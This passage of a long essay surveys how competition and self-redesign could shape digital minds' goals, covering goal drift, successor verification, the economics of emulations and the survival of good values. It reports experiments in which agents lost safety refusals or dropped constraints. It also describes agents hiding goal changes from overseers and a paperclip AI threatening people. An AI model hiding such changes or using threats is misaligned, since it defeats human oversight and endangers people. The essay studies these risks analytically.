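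Some heritable changes also lie outside the file that the checksum protects. Yudkowsky mentions a machine with a faulty arm that builds machines with the same fault, although their instructions are intact, but doubts that such faults would affect reproduction enough to matter. They could matter more in AI agents, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its notes and other text in its context. The cheating in Vaid's experiments spread through such text, so a checksum on the models' weights would not have detected it.

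Even a small risk of goal change per redesign adds up. If each redesign has an independent 1% chance of changing a lineage's goal, about 37% of lineages still have their original goal after 100 redesigns (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and fewer than 1% after 500. For 99% of lineages to keep their original goal through 100 redesigns, agents would have to reduce the risk to about one in 10,000 per redesign. Nobody knows the real risk. It might fall as agents become better designers, or rise as they attempt more ambitious changes.

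### Why it is hard to check a successor

An agent could avoid this drift if it could check each new design before adopting it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the agent to an employer who decides exactly what an employee will be like, but who will be much less intelligent than that employee.

Omohundro expected agents to write their goals out, but no one can yet read off the goals of a trained neural network. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that these goals are spread across billions of weights, so the network can't simply copy them into a redesigned successor. It could train the successor with the same rewards it received, but the same rewards can produce different goals. In an experiment Salib describes, an AI got rewards for opening chests, each of which took one key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good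 strategy. When researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, as if it had learned to value the keys themselves.

Salib, a law professor, imagines an AI that learned to make paper clips and came to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor on the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure and a threat.

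Exact copies can also become rivals. If an AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy will aim to do the same, and the two will compete for metal. Salib thinks such goals are likely because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

Salib concludes that capable AIs would probably refuse to redesign themselves until they had learned to control their successors' goals. Progress would then stall at roughly human level, at least if the AIs had any say in it. There is little sign of such refusal so far. Claude has taken on a growing share of Anthropic's research, though this is weak evidence because it works under human supervision. A bigger problem for Salib's argument is that an AI that refuses may fall behind one that does not. Salib replies that AIs may be better than people at agreeing to stop, because there may be only a few capable ones at first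 and they could show one another their code.

There are also mathematical limits on how well any agent can check its successors. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic test that works for all possible programs can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof compares an old program that fails a task with a new one that begins by running the test on itself. If the test accepts the new program, the program fails the task, and if the test rejects it, it succeeds. So the test either accepts a program that is no better or rejects one that is. The same proof works for almost any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, which would include how well it serves its predecessor's goals.

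This is a worst case, and useful tests are still possible. An agent can avoid every bad successor if it also rejects some good ones. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does this by changing itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that any such machine misses infinitely many real improvements. Missing them could be a disadvantage under competition. Suppose a cautious agent becomes 1% more capable with each redesign, while a reckless one gains 2% but runs the 1% risk of goal change each time. After 100 redesigns, the cautious agent is 2.7 times as capable as at the start and the reckless one 7.2 times, though most reckless lineages have lost their original goals by then.

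Another difficulty with proof is the Löbian obstacle, named after the logician Martin Löb. A consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that an agent relying on such a system can't prove even its own present reasoning sound, let alone approve in advance whatever a successor might conclude. Logicians have found partial solutions, including endless sequences of agents in which each can justify starting the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Real agents would probably have to do the same, which would leave some risk at every redesign.

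### Drift in current agents

A series of updates can go wrong even if each one passes its test. In an example adapted from Moser and colleagues, a program can do ten tasks but scores zero because it does each too slowly to meet the test's time limit. Each update makes the program fast enough at one task but unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen to five, but it can do only five of the original ten tasks. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

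The version a test uses for comparison also matters. If the test allows each version to differ from the last in 2% of its answers, 25 updates could change half of the answers while every version passes. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for self-improving models, therefore measures each version's drift from the original model.

Experiments suggest that current agents drift easily. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code beforehand, but only 54.4% when it could consult these notes, although its weights had not changed. In another experiment, two small models trained themselves for 200 steps on tasks they had made up, and their safety scores declined gradually. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) likewise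 found that well-behaved agents soon abandoned the constraints they had learned in training when breaking them was rewarded.

Omohundro's argument is about agents that plan changes to themselves with their goals in mind, so none of this refutes it. The agents in these experiments had no instructions to preserve anything, and refusing harmful requests may be more of a habit than a goal. But the results do suggest that self-improvement doesn't preserve a trait unless something protects it, much as unselected traits decayed in Hintze's lineages. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the formal results on goal preservation are about idealised agents, and treats whether goals persist over long series of updates to language-model systems as an open question.

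### Safety pacts

Bostrom suggests a partial remedy that he calls a safety pact. Before an agent modifies itself, it gives others it trusts the power to reverse the change. They use this power if they believe the agent has changed in a way it would not have approved of beforehand. A digital mind could give this power to a copy of itself for a fixed period.

If such an overseer caught nine out of ten goal changes, the 1% risk in the earlier example would fall to about 0.1%. About 90% of lineages would then keep their goals through 100 redesigns, instead of 37%. After 1,000 redesigns, though, the share that had kept their goals would fall to 37%.

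The overseer can watch how the new agent behaves without reading its weights. But some changes may show only after the observation period ends, and an agent whose goals have changed has a reason to hide this until then. It is also unclear which version should be the overseer. A copy of the original agent keeps the original standards but will understand each new version less well, while a recent version will understand more but may have drifted from those standards itself. A rival that doesn't wait for approval can also redesign itself more often.

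### Selection among agents that never change

Error correction removes variation that comes from copying mistakes. According to Omohundro's argument, an agent will prevent goal changes that it can foresee and would reject. Safety pacts remove some changes that it failed to foresee. But agents may have different goals from the start, and none of these removes those differences.

Suppose every agent preserves its goals perfectly, and 1% of them want only to multiply, which makes their numbers grow 5% faster per generation than everyone else's. They make up half of the population after about 94 generations and 99% after about 188, even though no agent's goals have changed. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and would give up leisure to make more. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people beforehand.

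A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point about self-copying machines with a circuit that controls when they stop copying. If one machine lacks a working circuit and its copies inherit the defect, they can multiply out of control without evolving anything complex. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls replicators that always copy themselves exactly "units of selection" rather than units of evolution. Selection can change how common each type is, but no new types appear.

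Perfect inheritance even makes selection more reliable, since by Fisher's theorem average fitness then never falls. If competing agents preserved their goals, they would therefore stop searching for new ones, but most of the existing goals would still be lost. The fastest-growing original type would take over, as Harris's locked copies do, and only its goals would last.

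## What cheap copying and competition would do to minds

If the fastest-growing type of digital mind took over, competition would also shape how its members lived. According to an argument from economics, most of them would earn only enough to keep running. The writers who developed this argument mostly had emulations in mind (simulated human brains, also called uploads), but it applies to any software that can do human jobs and copy itself cheaply.

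### How income falls to the cost of running a mind

An early version comes from the economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*. He imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her skills but not her job, possessions or spouse. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it can start earning at once. If wages are high enough, she might agree even if the copy has to borrow the price of its own computer. Wages then fall in several steps:

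1. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, which lowers their wage.
2. She keeps making copies as long as the wage is above the minimum that, in her view, makes a copy's life worth living.
3. Another emulated lawyer may accept a lower minimum. That lawyer goes on copying after the first has stopped, and the wage falls further.
4. The copies also compete for computers, which raises the rent.
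5. Copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest minimum that any capable emulation accepts, or at the latest when it only just pays for the computer.

Even if most lawyers refused to make copies on these terms, wages would still fall, because copies of the few who agreed could fill any number of jobs.

In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that once emulations of 1,000 people compete for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, nearly all wages will be within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. In a passage of the book quoted on Econlib, he assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

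Bostrom makes the same argument with growth rates. Average income can rise only if the economy grows faster than the population, and a population of emulations might double in days. Suppose it doubles every week while output doubles every four weeks. After twelve weeks there are 4,096 times as many emulations and eight times as much output, so income per head is 1/512 of what it was. If the emulations earned 100 times their running costs at the start, they would reach subsistence after about nine weeks. From then on, the population could grow only as fast as the economy. A government that guaranteed every emulation a minimum income but let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

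A company pays no wage to an AI system it owns, but it similarly gains from running another copy as long as the copy's work brings in more than its computing power costs. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that mass production of digital minds could push wages down to what a machine needs, which may be too little for a human to live on.

Total wealth would still grow. Hanson expects people who own shares or land to get richer even as their labour loses its value, while people who own nothing would need help from taxes on emulations. The prediction of poverty applies to income per mind, and only if nobody effectively limits copying.

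### Why present abundance may be temporary

People can reproduce too, yet in rich countries most of them live far above subsistence. Bostrom gives two reasons. Human reproduction is slow, since a couple can have about one child a year and the child takes some fifteen years to mature. And most people don't want as many children as possible. If they did, men would donate to every sperm bank they could find, and few do. Evolution gave people other desires, such as for sex and for looking after children, which used to result in large families but often don't now that contraception exists.

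Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that human desires have not adapted to present conditions. If technology and society stopped changing, he would expect selection to adapt them, perhaps by spreading a stronger wish for children or a dislike of birth control. Some groups already grow much faster than others. Bostrom cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, a religious community opposed to contraception, which found that the average woman had nine children. At that rate, a group grows 4.5-fold each generation. If it started as one person in a million and the rest of the population stayed constant, it would become the majority after just over nine generations, or about 230 years. This assumes that no one leaves the group and that its customs never change, which is doubtful over such a long time.

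Emulations would face neither limit, because a copy is an adult from the start and inherits its original's willingness to make copies. If one emulation in a million were willing to copy itself and doubled its numbers every week while the others made no copies, its copies would be as numerous as the others in 20 weeks.

In *This is the Dream Time*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that economic growth must eventually slow. Even if income doubled only once a century, in a million years it would grow by a factor with about 3,000 zeros, while the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. He expects groups that breed quickly to bring most of humanity's distant descendants back to near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it. He calls the present a dream time because wealth protects people from the consequences of beliefs and values that don't help them survive or reproduce. Later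 generations, like early hunters, would be too poor to keep many of these, but Hanson still thinks they would be "basically happy".

The arithmetic shows that income can't keep doubling forever, but not that it must fall, since it could level off if reproduction slowed as well. A reader of the essay objected that free reproduction is an odd assumption, because whoever is in charge will tend to restrict it where it causes problems. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written almost 15 years later, Hanson concedes that he had thought too little about how hard and painful a return to strong selection might be.

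### Which parts of life would pay

Low income does not by itself make a mind joyless or empty. Hanson expects selection to favour the lineages that earn the highest long-term return, counting what they spend on new copies, new skills and leisure. Emulations that copied themselves recklessly would spread for a while and then lose out. Leisure that makes emulations work better would survive, but "frills" that don't earn back their cost would disappear.

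According to figures that Hanson uses, mental fatigue lowers a person's performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute, so workers should spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks. But an employer who can copy a rested mind may save money by doing without the sleep that people evolved to need. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), gives the example of an emulated surgeon who sleeps well once. The hospital saves a copy in that state and starts it up for the day's operations. When the copy tires, the hospital deletes it and starts the rested one again, so the surgeon never needs another night's sleep.

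Bostrom describes two ways this kind of saving could go badly wrong. He doesn't predict either, but sees no good reason to rule them out.

In the first, engineers learn to separate the modules of an emulated mind, such as those for arithmetic or language, and to connect them with modules from other minds. An emulation could then rent an arithmetic module whenever it has accounts to do. Later it might also rent a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to manage its life. Modules that follow a common standard work with more customers, so they spread. An emulation that did everything itself would lose ground to more efficient rivals. In the end there might be no complete minds left, only a very productive economy of parts with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom compares this to a world of corporations without people, and most of us value corporations only for what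 they do for people.

This depends on the parts working well separately. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, and both might have to fit the same executive, in which case human-sized bundles would remain the most efficient. Similarly, economists think companies employ people instead of buying every task on the market partly because arranging and checking each purchase takes time and money. Digital minds might need very little of either, but nobody knows whether that would be little enough to make separate modules more efficient.

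In the second scenario, minds stay whole and conscious but lose what they enjoy. Humour, love, games, music and friendship were useful to human ancestors, or at least came with traits that were. In a different economy, the fittest mind might be one that works nonstop at something dull, such as improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Minds that still cared about other things would not necessarily die out. Their numbers might stay the same while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom would still regard this as a disaster, because the hard workers would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

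### Whether play and art would survive as signals

Human ancestors danced and told jokes long before the present age of plenty, so abundance can't be the whole explanation for play and art. A common evolutionary explanation is that they are costly signals. Only a healthy peacock can support a huge tail, so a peahen can reliably judge his health by it. Wit or a fine singing voice may have worked the same way. If digital minds also needed to prove their qualities to one another, they might have reason to keep such displays.

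Bostrom has three objections. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and digital minds could reproduce without mating. Second, digital minds might have more efficient ways to prove their qualities, such as letting an auditor inspect them directly, much as a bank checks a borrower's accounts. Third, future displays might be as pleasing as a nightingale's song, but they might also use a lot of resources without being worth having. At ceremonies held by the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest, for example, rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

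The first objection is weaker for as long as minds keep human tastes. Hanson expects emulations to keep wanting sex and romance, although they don't need them to reproduce, because their brains are copies of human ones. The second objection assumes that auditors can find what they are looking for, but they can't yet do this with a trained network's goals, so displays might remain useful as evidence of loyalty or good intentions. Cheap copying strengthens the third objection. Once one mind has learned to write excellent poems, others can buy a copy of the skill, so a good poem no longer proves much about whoever presents it. Wasting computing power would still prove wealth, but that is more like burning blankets than writing poetry. Signalling therefore gives some reason to expect display in such a world, but much less reason to expect that the display will be art.

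### Groups of identical copies

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that groups of related copies would outcompete workers who compete individually, as Bostrom's do. He calls these groups superorganisms because their members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, as worker ants do for a colony. He made the same argument about intelligent software in general in a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

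The main advantage of such a group is that it can delete its members freely. They accept deletion, which a mind that wanted to go on living would try to avoid. The group can save a worker when it is most alert, run a copy for one short task, then delete that copy and load another. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group can also direct its own evolution by teaching thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the best pupil as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest with their consent.

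Deletion also keeps the group's members loyal. Copies start with the same values but may diverge as their experiences differ, so the group replaces each one with a fresh copy before its values change. The group can then trust its members without contracts or police. If it develops a better worker, it can also limit the number of copies to keep wages from falling, and spend the profit on further experiments.

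When emulations earn barely enough to keep running, even a modest advantage decides which ones survive. Suppose a computer costs one dollar a day to rent and a self-interested emulation earns one dollar a day on it. A group whose members each earn $1.20 can pay a higher rent and still break even. As the group grows, it bids the rent up towards $1.20, and the self-interested emulations can no longer afford to run.

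Shulman also imagines a war in which one side can destroy the other, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. This would be a terrible prospect for people who want to live, but a group that already deletes most of its members every day could recover by adding new hardware. The same discipline could make treaties easier to enforce, because joint teams of trusted copies could inspect each side.

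Some people might already be willing to be copied and erased. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Hanson expects selection to favour emulations that see the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party. Shulman and Bostrom note that if developers treated digital minds as they treat programs now, they would constantly erase old versions to make room for better ones.

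Copies don't always get on, however. Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly, and he suspects that a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different. Copies also tend to think alike, which is a weakness in creative work. As Salib argued, an AI that wants to be the one who does something will see its copy as a rival. Shulman's groups would need minds without such goals, but competition would select for such minds if the groups are as productive as he thinks.

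### Hanson's society of emulations

Hanson accepts low wages, hard work and short-lived copies, but thinks the lives involved could be good. In *The Age of Em*, most emulations are copies of the thousand or so most productive people. They might work twelve hours of each subjective day. "Spurs", copies that exist only for a short task or a single working day, do most of the work. Yet emulations need not suffer hunger, disease or pain, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. They fall in love, make friends and tend to be religious. Hanson says that being an emulation seems good to most of them.

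A pleasant virtual world is cheap compared with a house and garden, and retirement can be cheap too. In an example from Alexander's review, running an emulation at normal speed costs $100 a year, and an emulation with only $10 in savings wants to stop working. At 1% interest, its savings yield ten cents a year, which pays to run it at a thousandth of normal speed for as long as the data centre survives. It would experience about one week every twenty years.

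In another of Alexander's examples, which is harder to judge, an emulation spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer creates a thousand copies of it, has them work for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of leisure and may start the day cheerfully, but 99.9% of the days lived are working days. Whether this population counts as happy depends on how much a copy's memories of leisure matter compared with its own single day.

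In a discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to a later book by Bostrom, a reader objected that emulations that cared about comfort would lose to others that thought only of their jobs. Hanson replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. If so, comforts that required no extra money or attention would survive the competition, but by his own account of frills, other comforts would not.

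Hanson's emulations also stay human because he assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise a brain beyond a limited set of adjustments. Bostrom's first scenario begins once that assumption fails, so the two scenarios could describe successive periods. In MIT's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that the era of emulations may be over in a year or two. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years, which leaves plenty of time for selection.

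Hanson also assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which now looks wrong. AI systems already lead some of the research on their successors, while no one has emulated a human brain. The subsistence argument still applies to AI, because it requires only cheap copies that can do the work. Hanson's reassurance is harder to apply, because it depends on emulations having human feelings from the start.

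### Caplan's and Alexander's replies

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, thinks even emulations would not stay very human. In a review on Econlib (2016), he suggests that employers who can copy anyone would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. In a second Econlib post he adds that emulations would then differ little from other AI, so it makes no sense to discuss their love lives. He later wrote, more exactly, that most emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality", partly because most people, and therefore the law, would not regard them as human. This would be a form of breeder control in which the owners of the computers select which people to copy.

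Caplan also doubts that owners would keep emulations comfortable. In a further exchange on Econlib, he asks why owners would not threaten them with pain, as Stalin's and Hitler's labour camps did with prisoners. Hanson replies that he never claimed emulations would be free. In his book he argues that slavery would bring little profit, because free emulations would work for barely more than they cost to run.

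That reply works if slaves and free workers produce the same amount. If fear raised output by a fifth, slave owners could outbid other employers for computers, just as Shulman's groups could. Competition would instead eliminate the use of fear if it made minds less inventive or more likely to sabotage their work. So the dispute is largely about what motivates good work, which may differ between jobs. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that he reviewed the economic literature on slavery and found no support for the claim that emulations would be so docile that they lacked human personalities. Companies own today's AI models outright, which fits what Caplan expects of the law, although courts might treat a simulated person differently from a language model.

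Caplan concludes in another Econlib post that at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book are wrong. Hanson answers in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that most of the book doesn't depend much on how docile emulations are. That may be true of the chapters on cooling pipes and city layouts, but whether the emulations' lives would be worth living depends heavily on their docility.

Alexander admires the book but is wary of its method. Hanson often assumes that stronger competition will lead people to the most efficient institutions, which Alexander calls a dangerous assumption for a forecaster. John Watkins, whom Hanson cites as an accurate forecaster, predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander counts only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions as even somewhat correct. The warning also applies to Bostrom's darker scenarios, which assume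 that competition will find the most efficient arrangement and keep nothing else. Human societies keep many inefficient habits, though copied minds, unlike people, might double in number every week.

### When competition produces values people recognise

In a keynote at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned whether competition leads to the loss of values. He pointed out that bacteria and plankton live at subsistence, but no single super-plankton has replaced the others. An organism with a limited energy budget can't be best at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others. When one species becomes very common, its rivals also gain more from evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

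Millidge recognises that diversity is not the same as value, since plankton presumably have no values. His more important example is humans, whose ancestors also lived under harsh competition, which produced affection, curiosity and anger at cheats. He thinks these are not arbitrary, because each has a function. Friends help one another through hard times, curiosity leads to useful discoveries, and anger discourages cheating. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight among themselves. Ideals such as honour and justice came later, as societies turned these drives into rules they could teach.

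Millidge thinks cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions:

- Power is spread evenly enough for a coalition to restrain any one agent.
- Agents can gain by working together.
- Cheating is possible, so agents need ways to prevent and punish it.
- Agents meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.
- They can communicate well.
- They can't work out the best move in every situation, so they rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

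An agent has more to lose by cheating a partner it will meet again. Suppose two agents each earn 3 points in every round in which both cooperate and 1 point when both cheat. An agent that cheats a cooperating partner earns 5, but the partner never cooperates again. If there is a 90% chance of another round each time, a game lasts ten rounds on average. Cooperating throughout then earns each agent about 30 points, while an agent that cheats from the start earns about 14, with 5 from the first round and 9 from the rest. If they meet only once, cheating a cooperating partner earns 5 points instead of 3.

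AI systems might not meet all these conditions. One system could become more powerful than all the others combined. Two systems that each had a single goal, such as making paper clips or making staplers, would have less to trade than people who want many things. If AIs could read one another's minds, cheating might become impossible, and the values that people developed to control cheating would lose their purpose. Very intelligent AIs might also calculate in each case whether cooperating benefits them, and never form a habit of honesty.

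Minds might even merge. Millidge argues that ancient empires stopped growing largely because rulers could not trust their generals. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Minds might then combine as single cells once combined into animals, with members as specialised as liver cells. The combined mind would resemble Shulman's groups, and its specialised members would resemble Bostrom's modules. Selection could also start again inside it if one part began to multiply for its own benefit, which Millidge compares to cancer.

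Readers of the published talk objected that a strategic agent can act like a friend because friendship currently benefits it, and will stop as soon as betrayal benefits it more. One reader argued that habits learned for their usefulness are fragile in this way, whereas people care about their friends for the friends' own sake. Cooperation among AIs might also exclude humans, as human cooperation has mostly excluded animals. Millidge agreed that competition does not systematically produce goodness, but he claims that it can and that it did in human evolution.

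This refutes the idea that subsistence must destroy everything people value. But human kindness evolved in minds that no one could copy, merge or take apart, and digital minds would not have those limits.

### What each side needs to be true of consciousness

Hanson's emulations can have good lives only if they have experiences, which requires that simulating a brain in enough detail reproduces its feelings as well as its behaviour. In 1994 Hanson argued only that an emulation would act as if it had feelings, so many people would believe that it did. Caplan complains that Hanson claims to leave open whether emulations have feelings, while writing as if they were as human as anyone. Hanson's argument also depends on feelings surviving selection, and on work being pleasant on the whole for the minds that do it best.

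Bostrom's first scenario is possible only if consciousness depends on something that efficient work does not require. For example, consciousness might arise only when a single mind combines perception, memory and planning. Splitting these functions among separate modules could then end consciousness while the work continued. But if every system capable of such work is conscious, outsourcing can't leave the world without conscious beings, although those beings might be strange networks of modules.

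Selection acts on what minds do and the resources they use, so if a conscious worker and an unconscious one behaved identically and used the same resources, competition would not favour either. Competition would tend to preserve consciousness if some valuable ability depended on it, and to remove it if it used even slightly more computing power for no gain. If consciousness made no difference, it could be lost through random drift, like the unselected traits in Hintze's lineages, unless exact copying or a deliberate choice preserved it.

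The second scenario requires that misery or indifference drive work at least as well as enjoyment. Human experience is a poor guide to whether this would be true of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures because a few seconds in a fire can kill an animal, while no single meal benefits it nearly as much. Designers of digital minds would not have to copy this imbalance. If pleasure motivated workers just as well at the same cost, competition would allow happy workers but not guarantee them.

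Millidge explains how friendly behaviour could evolve, but his argument would apply equally well to agents that feel nothing. Another of his readers said that a world of corporations alone would be dead, however well they kept their agreements. Shulman and Bostrom note that some philosophers think an unconscious agent with goals of its own could still matter morally. On that view, even Bostrom's economy of modules might contain someone whose interests count, though whether such lives would make up for what had disappeared is a separate question.

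## Whether agents that value more than growth can keep up

Minds that care about music or friendship fall behind if they spend resources on these things while their rivals put everything into growth. But a far-sighted agent could grow first and spend later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this possibility in a July 2025 talk on whether good values can survive a very long competition. By good values he means caring about things like happiness, beauty and the protection of the weak. He assumes that a good future needs powerful agents who are trying to bring it about, though he grants that this isn't obvious.

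### Human labour and human values

Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Most people who work for a living combine all three, because they work partly for their own benefit.

AI may separate an agent's values from its abilities. Carlsmith expects machines to outcompete human workers at almost every job once the technology is mature. People may still prefer a human priest or poet, but they would need money to pay one. Human values could still be competitive if AIs worked on people's behalf. Your AI would earn money, defend your property and give you the proceeds to spend on whatever you enjoy. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and isn't sure that values and abilities can be separated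 so cleanly, but it helps to isolate the problem.

Much research on AI safety is about how to get an AI to pursue good goals. This may take extra effort, since it is easier to train an AI to attract clicks, which anyone can count, than to do good. Carlsmith supposes that researchers have eliminated the need for this extra effort. Good values could still be a handicap because of their content. For example, an AI that fully shares an honest owner's values will not lie to win a contract.

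### Races that leave everyone worse off

Competition can also do damage without favouring bad values. In an arms race, two states each build more weapons because the other does, though both would rather spend the money elsewhere. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases because everyone involved would gain from an agreement, and better technology may make agreements easier to keep.

His other example is a race to settle space, in which everyone wastes resources to go faster. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled such a race. A probe, which Hanson calls a seed, lands at a star and builds a colony. The colony grows for a while and then launches seeds towards other stars, but dust and breakdowns destroy most of them on the way. Nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled stars, so whoever arrives first gets the star. On average, the number of seeds that a colony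 delivers to new stars is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the amount of resources the colony has built up by the launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip.

Suppose that one seed in 500 survives, and that a flight of ten light-years takes 20 years. A colony that grows for 100 years can launch 1,000 seeds, so it founds two new colonies on average. If it launches after 90 years, it can send only 500 seeds and founds one. But the lineage that launches earlier takes 110 years per step instead of 120, so after 12,000 years it is about 1,090 light-years from home, while the other has covered 1,000. The slower lineage has more offspring, but they arrive at stars that the faster one already holds. A colony that launched even earlier would found fewer than one new colony on average, and its lineage would die out. At the frontier, selection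 therefore favours the fastest lineages that can just replace themselves. As Hanson writes in *The Great Filter*, colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long become outnumbered.

Tough seeds are also very valuable at the frontier. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed to the square root of the original number. A colony that would need a trillion ordinary seeds to get one through would need only a million tougher ones, so it should be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each.

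Hanson compares the result to a wildfire. Colonists use up whatever supports fast growth and leave behind resources that would take too long to exploit, such as most starlight. Descendants who fall behind the frontier but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after it instead of building lasting civilisations.

Hanson's race differs somewhat from the one Carlsmith describes, because Hanson's frontier colonists would not regret it. The first colonists might all prefer to go more slowly, and a treaty could help them. But selection gradually replaces them with colonists who mainly value staying in front and would have no use for a treaty, so there may be only a limited time in which to stop the race. Hanson (2008) later wrote that which personalities end up settling space depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

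Selection in the model also needs many generations to work. The model's colonists travel short distances, whereas *Space races* describes settlement by long-range probes, which takes few generations and limited resources. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that a single solar system could supply a probe for every reachable galaxy. If so, the values of whoever launched those probes would matter much more than selection along the way.

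### Copying a rival's strategy

An agreement can end a race that nobody wants, but it may not help agents whose values put them at a disadvantage. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers when their values would not do so. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with goals people don't share could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much. Their influence must be flexible, meaning that they can decide later what to use it for.

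The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some games an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy.

If AIs with such goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%, people could form 99 groups, each as large as the AIs'. If every group does as well as the AIs, people end up with about 99% of the influence. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. He lists eleven ways the assumption that every group can do as well could fail, starting with people's inability to build AIs that share their goals. But he thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point, partly because a majority can often stop a dangerous minority.

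Shulman had made a similar argument about space in 2012. He imagined the Eudaimonians, a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and their neighbours the Locusts, who only want to expand. He concluded that the Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast, because they could wait until their probes had reached the most distant galaxies before creating any happy lives. The probes would need vast amounts of data for navigation and construction anyway, so adding instructions about what to do at the end might slow them by one part in a trillion. That would put them a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts after ten billion light-years.

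Hanson agreed that competing as aggressively as everyone else and then stopping could work, but said that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience. The strategy still requires the probes to keep their goals through any redesigns on the way.

### Values that cannot wait

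Some good values do not allow such a delay. People who care about those alive today have to spend money on them now, which slows their own growth.

Suppose two agents each earn 3% per period on everything they own. One reinvests all of it. The other spends a third of its earnings on making present lives better, so it grows by only 2%. The ratio of the first agent's holdings to the second's then rises by just under 1% per period. If the reinvestor starts with 1% of all resources, the number of periods it needs to reach 99% is

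n = ln(99 × 99) / ln(1.03 / 1.02) ≈ 940

After 100 periods, however, it still has only 2.6%, and the generous agent has the rest. If each period is a year, its handicap hardly matters over a century but decides the outcome over a millennium.

The generous agent also gets richer in absolute terms. After 940 periods, it would have more than 100 million times as much as at the start, if there were room for that much growth. Its falling share becomes a serious problem when resources run out or when the larger agent can take what the generous one has.

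Christiano considers a case in which people use only a tenth of their resources to influence the distant future, while AIs with 1% of all resources use everything they have. The AIs' share of influence would then be about 9% instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-off loss, which a majority might partly recover by taxing savers. The loss is one-off if people set their tenth aside and let it grow untouched, but it compounds, as in the example above, if they keep drawing on it.

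People are also fragile. An AI that wants only paper clips could threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and people might have no equally effective threat in return. Christiano mentions storing people and reviving them later, but he expects that most people would be very unhappy if this were necessary.

### Locust-like values

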